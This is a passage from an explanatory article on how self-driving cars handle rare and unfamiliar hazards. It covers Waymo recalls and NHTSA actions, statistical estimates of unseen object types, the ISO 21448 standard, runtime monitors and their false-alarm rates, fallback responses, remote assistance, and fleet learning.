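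Waymo reported in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that its software may have wrongly predicted the towed pickup's motion. In its public account of the crashes, Waymo (2024) blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck. The direction a vehicle points is normally a good clue to where it will go next, but this pickup pointed one way, travelled another, and didn't follow in line behind the tow truck. Software that relied on orientation could have expected the pickup to move out of the way, though the filing doesn't include the predicted path.

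Waymo updated all 444 affected cars between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024. It described such combinations of vehicles as exceptionally rare, which seems fair, but two of its cars encountered this one within minutes of each other, and both made the same mistake because they ran the same software.

### Obstacles detected and dismissed

A car may measure an obstacle correctly and decide that it doesn't matter. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it drove into a wooden utility pole. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), this could happen when four conditions held at once:

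- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system had given the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else nearby would have made the car keep away.

The filing doesn't define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how much harm hitting the object would do. Without such an estimate, a car would brake for every plastic bag. The pole's score was far too low. *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a commentary on a road safety blog, suggests that the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that the fault was revealed only because the car pulled over where the map seemed to show a safe space. The filing doesn't explain how a low score for utility poles got through code reviews, simulation and road testing, a question the commentary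 also raises.

Waymo updated the software in its 672 affected cars to respond better to poles and added a hard road edge beside poles to the cars' map. The map change works only for permanent objects, so it would not help with something like a mattress.

Collisions with gates and chains are harder to classify as perception failures. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into how well Waymo's cars detect and respond to traffic control devices and avoid stationary and "semi-stationary" objects. It cited seven collisions with gates or chains between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo later reported nine more. None caused an injury. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the software detected the barrier or how it responded to the detection, but does not give the number for each cause.

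A chain across a driveway is thin enough to return few laser points, so in some of these collisions the car may not have detected the barrier at all. It is also unclear from the filing whether the software had a class for chains or gates. Of the Waymo recalls discussed here, this one still comes closest to involving a new category, and the problem took time to fix. Waymo had already listed these barriers as a weakness and was working on updates when the investigation began. It released the final update on 7 November 2024 and had installed it on the whole fleet by 26 December. The company reports that the update made such collisions much less likely. The last of the nine extra collisions happened on 11 December, during this rollout, and the filing doesn't include the software version that car was running.

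Fallen power and telephone lines present a similar problem, and two crash reports suggest that cars respond to them differently. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, which republishes a report Waymo sent to the regulator, describes a car in Atlanta in November 2025 that slowed and moved left for a fallen line but still touched it. In April 2026, another Waymo car in Atlanta drove straight into a line hanging across the road at 32 mph (51 km/h), according to a second *NHTSA SGO crash report* on the same site. The first car had clearly detected something, but the second may have missed the line or detected it and dismissed it.

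### Hazards recognised without a suitable response

Waymo's problem with flooded roads was a clearer case of failure at the last step. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road that detected a flooded lane it might not be able to cross could slow down without stopping. Better detection wouldn't have fixed this, because the car had already detected the water. The recall followed an incident in San Antonio, Texas, in which a robotaxi drove into a flooded road, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

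School buses are a known class with a special rule that drivers must stop while the bus has its stop arm out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus in September 2025, then drove on before the bus folded its arm away. Waymo changed the software that November. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the school bus violations happened after the company said it had installed the fix.

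Closed lanes on freeways have caused the longest series of failures. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active roadworks. One passenger told CBS News that his car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, with police in the distance (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

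Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two explanations, joined by "and/or": in some cases the software failed to recognise the construction zone, and in others it gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second is a poor choice between dangers, which a car could make even if it had identified every cone. For example, it might have moved between the cones to keep away from a merging lorry.

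Construction sites use familiar objects such as cones, signs and barriers, but each site arranges them differently. The learned models in Fail2Drive had similar trouble with altered construction sites, though that doesn't prove that Waymo's software relies on the same shortcuts.

The June recall covered 3,871 cars. Waymo's update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones higher priority than other hazards, and made a car slow down if it might be in one. The company also worked to keep its cars away from planned closures and made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

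The problem returned in the autumn, when 11 Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes after 1 October, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Three did so on 9 November, three days after the company restricted where its cars could drive, to keep them away from closures. California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company stopped freeway driving nationwide. On 19 November, it filed another recall, covering about 4,500 cars. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events, and as of 20 November it was still working on a fix.

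These repeated failures suggest that the June update didn't solve the general problem. Outsiders can't tell how often it helped, because they don't know how many construction zones the cars handled correctly.

### Emergency scenes and "edge cases"

In a letter to developers of driverless cars on 8 July 2026, NHTSA described cars that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called this a "functional insufficiency" and wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". Developers often use that term for rare situations at the limits of what a system was designed for.

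One driver may seldom come across a burning building, but thousands of robotaxis in large cities will pass fires and crashes regularly, so their developers can collect examples and train on them. Any particular arrangement will still be rare, such as a fire hose across one lane with an officer waving cars into the other. A car that has learned to recognize a fire engine still has to work out where it may drive.

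NHTSA asked the companies to attend meetings by the end of July and present solutions. The letter named no company, but The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* says the details point to Waymo, which has the largest robotaxi fleet in the country. Waymo didn't immediately respond to Shepardson (*Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026) and declined to comment to Axios (*Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses*, 2026). At the time of the Axios report, NHTSA had not opened a formal safety investigation, though it often does so for similar concerns.

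In November 2026, Waymo filed a recall over intersections where a person directs the traffic. In the crash that prompted it, a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The car had apparently interpreted the signal correctly but had difficulty determining what to do once it could no longer see the officer. Waymo finished installing the update on 6 November. A spokesperson told Engadget that this recall and the one for closed lanes were "standard steps" in the company's approach to safety as it expands into more complex driving.

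Smoke, one of the warning signs in the regulator's letter, also led to Zoox's recall in July 2026. Heavy smoke is hard to classify as an object type, and it can mislead both lidar and cameras. A car may block a fire engine if it stops whenever it detects smoke, but if it drives on, it can't identify what is inside the smoke.

### Why the average can be good

Despite these cases, Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers. Waymo (2026) compared more than 220 million miles of driverless travel, through March 2026, with human driving in the same areas over the same period. Its cars had 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer that caused any reported injury, regardless of fault. Waymo did the analysis itself, but small errors in the comparison could not account for differences this large.

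The overall crash rate can fall sharply while one kind of crash becomes more common. As a hypothetical example, suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over some distance, 95 of them ordinary and 5 involving unusual objects. If robotaxis had 8 ordinary crashes and 10 involving unusual objects over the same distance, they would have 82% fewer crashes overall but twice as many involving unusual objects. Waymo's headline figures group crashes by severity, so they can't be used to confirm or rule out such a split.

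Most driving involves ordinary traffic, where a robotaxi's clearest advantages are that it doesn't get drunk, tired or distracted by a phone. A fleet that meets a certain rare object once every 10 million miles will meet it about 22 times in 220 million miles. Even if it failed every time, those failures might hardly change its overall crash rate. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash.

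Many of the failures that led to recalls also don't appear in the injury figures. The collisions with the towed pickup, the utility pole, and the gates and chains hurt nobody. Crash rates don't include a robotaxi that enters a closed lane and leaves without hitting anything, or one that delays an ambulance, even if the delay harms the patient. The construction-zone failures in Waymo's 2026 recalls began in April, just after the period the comparison covers.

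Failures can also cluster, because cars in a fleet share their software and the same scene can lead one after another to make the same mistake. Human drivers make their mistakes mostly independently, so if one misjudges a towed pickup, the next will probably get it right. Two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup, five entered closed construction zones in Phoenix on one day in April, and seven drove into closed lanes around San Francisco on one day in May. An annual average does not show this kind of risk. However, a working fix can correct a mistake in every car in a fleet within weeks, which is not possible with human drivers.

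Human drivers also handle unusual objects badly. The debris crashes in the AAA Foundation's estimate mostly involved ordinary cars. To compare robotaxis with human drivers, researchers would need to know how often each hits a chain, a fallen line or a mattress when they encounter one. These rates are hard to measure because a driver who clips a chain and damages only the paint has little reason to report it.

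## Testing for the unknown and falling back safely

Developers can't test a car on an object that nobody has thought of, but they can estimate how often their cars will meet new types of object and prepare a safe response for when a car can't tell what is ahead.

### How often the next object will be new

Suppose a test fleet keeps a log of every object it passes, sorted by type. Some types appear thousands of times and others only once. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the types that appear once to estimate the chance that the next object will be of a type missing from the log:

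chance of a new type ≈ types that appear exactly once / all objects in the log

If 300 types appear once among 1,000,000 objects, the chance is 300/1,000,000 = 0.03%, or about one object in 3,300.

Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains the formula as a repeated test. Each test removes one object from the full log and checks whether its type still appears among the others. The type is missing only if it appeared once in the full log. Repeating the test for each of the 1,000,000 objects finds a missing type 300 times.

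The estimate assumes that each object is an independent draw from the same roads. Twenty frames of one mattress must therefore count as one object, and a log from one city may not apply to another. If the fleet logs 10,000 objects in a new city, and 40 of them are of types seen only once there and never in the old log, the estimated chance that the next object there is of a new type is 40/10,000 = 0.4%, about 13 times the earlier estimate.

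More driving lowers the chance of encountering a new type, but how quickly depends on how heavy the tail of the distribution is. In a heavy-tailed distribution, rare types are so numerous that together they make up a substantial share of encounters. In a common model, the frequency of the i-th most common type is proportional to i^(−β), where a β closer to 1 means a heavier tail. The chance of a new type then shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−(β − 1)/β), where n is the number of objects in the log. Reducing that chance from 0.03% to 0.003% takes 100 times as many logged objects if β = 2, and 100,000 times as many if β = 1.25.

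Good-Turing can estimate the unseen share accurately for heavy tails like these, but it fails for some very light ones. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method is accurate for every possible distribution.

The answer also depends on what counts as a type. A folded mattress is a new type if the log lists only flat mattresses, but not if the log has an entry for "furniture". In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) split 14 activities recorded by wearable motion sensors into 78 types, based on the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. When they divided the data even more finely, about 95% of it fell into types with fewer than five examples. Their datasets were small and none came from driving, so the 95% figure is weak evidence about cars.

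Their measure is still useful because one example of a mattress is rarely enough to train on. It gives the share of encounters with types that have fewer than a chosen number of examples. Suppose that share is 2%, and a model is right 99.9% of the time on well-covered types but only 50% of the time on the others. About nine in ten of its errors then come from that 2% of encounters. Pal and colleagues also propose weighting each type by the harm it could do, since a new kind of litter bin on the pavement matters less than a new kind of obstacle in the lane.

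### What zero failures can prove

A developer may also want to know how reliably a car handles the unusual objects it meets. Under the rule of three, a car that fails in none of n independent trials has a true failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is because a car with failure rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of succeeding n times in a row, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A car that avoids 1,000 mattresses in a row may therefore still hit up to three in every thousand.

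If a car meets a mattress once every 10 million miles, it must drive 3 billion miles to meet 300 of them. Avoiding them all would only show that its failure rate is below 1%. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a similar calculation for serious accidents. He recommends testing for three to ten times the distance expected between accidents. For one accident per 100 million miles, he gets a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world. Test tracks and simulators are safer, and simulators are also much cheaper, but he objects that both test only things people have thought of.

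The trials must also involve the same system in the same surroundings. Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that any software update or change in the environment may invalidate earlier miles. A company that updates its cars every few weeks therefore can't simply add up all the miles they have driven.

### How ISO 21448 treats unknown hazards

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, calls for this kind of statistical evidence. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns systems that work as designed but whose design or abilities are inadequate. A separate standard covers broken parts and software faults. ISO (2022) calls a circumstance that exposes a weakness in a system's design or abilities a "triggering condition". A mattress lying flat in the lane could be a triggering condition for a detector that treats low, pale shapes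 as background, and the hazardous behaviour might be driving on at full speed.

The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developer knows about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. A mattress that nobody has considered starts as unknown and hazardous. When a tester discovers the failure, it becomes known and hazardous, and a successful fix makes it known and harmless. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that developers must evaluate known hazards explicitly, but can show only through statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough.

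Under the SOTIF standard, a developer sets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate, and a validation target that would show the criterion is met. If the criterion is one hazardous event per million hours, the rule of three gives a target of 3 million hours without such an event. The standard leaves the choice of numbers to the developer. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard instead suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk.

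One of these methods varies known scenarios, systematically or at random. This can reveal that a car misses a mattress in rain or at an odd angle, but it can't produce objects missing from the simulator's library. The standard therefore also requires developers to plan, before release, how they will monitor their cars on the road. A second edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* reached the working-draft stage in July 2026.

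### Why most alarms are false

On the road, a car can use a runtime monitor, software that raises an alarm when the driving system seems unreliable, for example when part of the image has a high anomaly score. Even an accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms because real hazards are rare.

Suppose 1 frame in 100,000 contains an unknown hazard, and a monitor flags 95% of these frames but also 0.1% of ordinary ones. In 10 million frames, it would flag 95 of the 100 that contain a hazard and about 10,000 that don't, so only about 0.94% of its alarms would be real. At ten frames per second, it would produce a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. For half of its alarms to be real, it could flag only about 1 in 105,000 ordinary frames.

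Published monitors are less accurate than this. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests monitors that predict when a driving model's plan will lead to a collision. With one false alarm every two minutes, the best monitor caught 34% to 54% of the collision episodes. Catching 71% to 84% meant accepting a false alarm every 30 seconds. The test data covered only 50 minutes of driving, so by the rule of three, even a monitor with no false alarms in the test could raise more than three an hour on the road.

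*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) examines monitors that compare a driving VLA's planned path with its written reasoning. One monitor flagged 6 of 9 unsafe plans but also 44 of 91 safe ones, so 12% of its alarms were correct. If 1 plan in 100,000 were unsafe, rather than almost 1 in 10 as in this test, about 1 alarm in 70,000 would be correct. This monitor also took a median of 27 seconds to reach a verdict, although a faster model in the same test produced about ten verdicts per second.

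Robots have the same problem. *RESCUE* (2026) set a monitor to a 5% false-alarm rate on one set of robot attempts, but the rate rose to 26.5% in the actual test. In one test setting, its alarms were no better timed than random ones, about 73% of which came too late to help. Scores for such monitors can also be misleading. Every failed attempt in the data ran out of time, so a monitor could score well just by flagging long attempts. Correcting for length lowered one simple monitor's score from 0.979 to 0.637, where 0.5 is chance.

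### Combining frames and sensors

A developer can make the car wait until several frames in a row, or two different sensors, agree that something is wrong. How much this helps depends on whether the errors are independent. The table uses the same imaginary monitor and assumes that the hazard stays in view:

| Condition for an alarm | Hazards caught | Ordinary frames flagged | Alarms that are real |
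|---|---|---|---|
| One frame, one sensor | 95% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.94% |
| Three frames in a row, independent errors | 86% | 1 in a billion | 99.99% |
| Three frames in a row, each false alarm 90% likely to continue into the next frame | 86% | 1 in 1,200 | 1% |
| Two sensors agree, independent errors | 90% | 1 in a million | 90% |
| Two sensors agree, 10% of false alarms affect both | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 8% |

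Errors in consecutive frames are rarely independent. A shadow that looks like an obstacle will look much the same a tenth of a second later. *TRIM* (2026), which uses a 3D detector's internal numbers to judge when its output is unreliable, measures the effect. At a setting that caught 95% of the unreliable cases, using eight frames instead of one lowered the false-alarm rate only from 82.6% to 77.4%.

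A second type of sensor should help more, because a shadow on the road doesn't affect lidar. But smoke and spray can mislead both cameras and lidar, and two models trained on the same labels may miss the same objects. Requiring both sensors to agree also means ignoring a hazard that only one can detect, such as a mattress lying between two lidar beams. If either sensor alone can trigger an alarm, the car catches more hazards but has almost twice as many false alarms.

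### Slowing, stopping and staying away

A graded response doesn't make an alarm more likely to be real, but it makes false alarms less costly. Acting on an alarm is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × C,

where p is the chance that the alarm is real, H is the harm that acting would prevent, and C is the harm of acting for no reason. With p = 0.94%, H must be about 105 times as large as C. Braking hard in dense traffic may not meet that condition, since the driver behind could be too close. Easing off the accelerator probably does.

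Under the same assumptions as before, slowing from 108 to 80 km/h also cuts the stopping distance from 105 metres to about 63. The lower speed gives the sensors more time to examine the object, and the car can brake harder if the alarm persists. Uber's test car, by contrast, waited one second before it began to brake.

Under ISO 21448, a car that can't continue its trip should reach a "minimal risk condition", a state that reduces the danger. This often means stopping, but some places are dangerous to stop in. A car that halts in a motorway lane becomes an unexpected obstacle, and one that halts on a railway crossing is in more danger than if it had kept going. Koopman and Widen (2024) add that a car which immobilises itself to avoid a crash can block emergency vehicles. This lowers the car's own risk but endangers people waiting for an ambulance. Freezing can also be unsafe for a robot arm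 that is holding a hot pan or has trapped someone's hand.

Developers can also limit where, when and how fast a car drives. The standard calls these limits the operational design domain. Waymo narrowed its domain when it stopped freeway driving in November 2026. A mattress can fall off a trailer on any street, but a car on a slower street can stop in a shorter distance, about 30 metres at 50 km/h.

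### Letting a slower model choose the response

Language models encode a lot of knowledge about unusual hazards, but they may take seconds to answer. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha et al., 2024) describes AESOP, a system that combines a fast check with a slow one. The fast check uses a smaller language model to turn a description of the scene into a list of numbers, then compares it with lists from earlier, uneventful trips. If the scene is too different, a larger language model chooses among fallback plans that engineers have prepared. Until the larger model answers, the robot moves only in ways that keep all of those plans possible.

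Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, remove the need for a fixed set of plans. Their system, FORTRESS, does the slow reasoning before anything goes wrong:

1. While the robot works normally, a VLM looks for places that match a general description, such as "vacant road shoulders", and the system stores their positions.
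2. Another model lists general kinds of danger, such as "near human" or "high temperature".
3. The system converts these dangers, and descriptions of scenes known to be safe, into lists of numbers. For each danger, it sets a cutoff that nearly all of the safe scenes stay beyond.
4. When a monitor raises an alarm, a fast planner looks for a path to one of the stored places and avoids any area whose description falls inside a cutoff.

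In one test, a ladder counted as safe but a person standing on one did not, although the robot had no earlier example of such an accident. On descriptions from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, the best version of FORTRESS correctly classified 82% of the unsafe descriptions and 98% of the safe ones. The reasoning model o4-mini, asked on the spot, identified all the unsafe ones but wrongly rejected 30% of the safe ones. FORTRESS's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe descriptions, was 90% with one text model but only 66% with another.

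FORTRESS doesn't solve the detection problem, because it takes the monitor's alarm as given and relies on object detectors to describe what is near each place. If they miss a mattress on the hard shoulder, the description won't include it.

The slow model can also fail to answer. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a system for ships in which a VLM chooses an evasive manoeuvre from a numbered list after an alert. If the answer is late or invalid, the ship holds its position and notifies a remote operator. Holding position is a sensible default in open water, but a car in moving traffic rarely has an equally safe option.

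### Asking a person for help

Robotaxi companies use remote assistants, people who respond to a car's queries or suggest what it should do. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that robotaxis can't currently operate widely without them. He says remote help is safe only if the car requests it when needed and the assistant understands the situation, has enough time and control to resolve it, and rarely makes mistakes.

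The car's part may be the hardest, because when a car labels a mattress "truck" with 83% confidence, nothing obvious would trigger a request for help. Time is also short. Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complicated scene, and a car at 100 km/h travels more than 550 metres in 20 seconds. Remote assistants can help a car that has already stopped in front of a mattress, but they can't keep a fast-moving car from hitting one.

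A company also needs enough assistants to handle surges in requests. If 3,000 cars each request help once every five hours and each request takes two minutes, 20 assistants are busy on average. If a power cut then switches off the traffic lights and 1,000 cars request help at once, those 20 assistants need 100 minutes to answer them all, and many of the cars may be blocking junctions while they wait.

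In a presentation, Koopman (2026) argues that anyone who affects the car's behaviour has a role in safety, including the remote assistants that some companies describe as mere advisers. ISO 21448 also covers remote assistance when it can lead to hazards.

### Learning from the fleet

These responses deal with one encounter at a time. A company can also collect recordings of unusual encounters, label them and retrain its software, much as open-world detectors add new classes. False alarms are a problem here too, because staff can check only so many recordings. In *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026), the best method found 54% of the anomalies at a false positive rate of 5%, but only 27% at 1%.

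Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, published a detailed account of its method in May 2026. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) reports that more than 8 million vehicles upload data every day, but calls more data "necessary, but not sufficient". Its founder and its chief technology officer explain why in two accompanying articles. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) calculate that, for a very simple neural network, the training needed to learn a situation grows with 1/p², where p is how often the situation occurs. A situation ten times rarer therefore needs about 100 times as much training, because random variation in the common examples obscures the rare ones. They conjecture that larger networks do at least as badly.

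Mobileye's answer is to find groups of failures and train on them directly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, describe an AI agent called Meteor that does this:

1. Meteor examines a failure and suggests a cause in words. In one example, the model gives too little weight to small, low obstacles that blend into the road.
2. It searches millions of hours of recordings for similar scenes.
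3. It tests the model on those scenes. If the model does much worse than average, Meteor accepts the explanation.
4. It sends the scenes to be used in training. If there are too few, a second tool, Genario, generates artificial ones with different objects, light and weather.

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so rare situations have little effect on the result. Mobileye instead tries to minimise the error in the worst group of situations, averaged over many variations within that group. This seems well suited to objects like mattresses, but Mobileye gives no figures for how much Meteor has reduced failures. Meteor also starts from failures that the company has already identified, so it can't be used to investigate a missed mattress if no label or other sensor reveals the mistake. Mobileye deliberately leaves out "black swans", combinations of events too unusual to train for.

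### Whether fixes can shrink the tail

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the long tail huge but "enumerable" with the right tools. Koopman doubts that developers can work through it case by case, and in a 2018 presentation he explains why using two imaginary cars. Each car drives a billion test miles and meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, so each has about 1,000 surprises.

The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. In a billion miles, it meets each kind about ten times, and its developer can fix them all. The second car faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. Over the same distance, it meets 1,000 surprises, nearly all of them different. Even if every fix works, its developer removes only about 1% of the kinds, and the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

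The disagreement is largely about how many kinds one fix can cover. Suppose the 100,000 kinds fall into 1,000 equally common groups, and one example is enough to fix a whole group, as Mobileye hopes. In a billion miles, the car would meet about 63% of the groups. Fixing those would raise the distance between surprises to about 2.7 million miles, far more than 1.01 million, but more than a third of the surprises would remain.

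Koopman gives reasons to expect less. Many surprises are unusual combinations of ordinary things, such as a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole, and the number of combinations is practically unlimited. Retraining may also fail to correct the behaviour, and he cites Waymo's repeated trouble with school buses. The world keeps changing, so new kinds of surprises appear while developers fix old ones. However, he doesn't claim to have measured the tail, and he puts a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide.

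Developers could test which of the two imaginary cars theirs resembles by applying the Good-Turing estimate to surprises instead of objects. For the car with 100 kinds of surprise, almost no kind would appear only once, so the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind would be close to zero. For the car with 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind, so the chance would be about 99%. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), a post on Koopman's blog, recommends tracking how often surprises arrive, including near misses. A rising rate may mean that the software has got worse or that the roads have changed.
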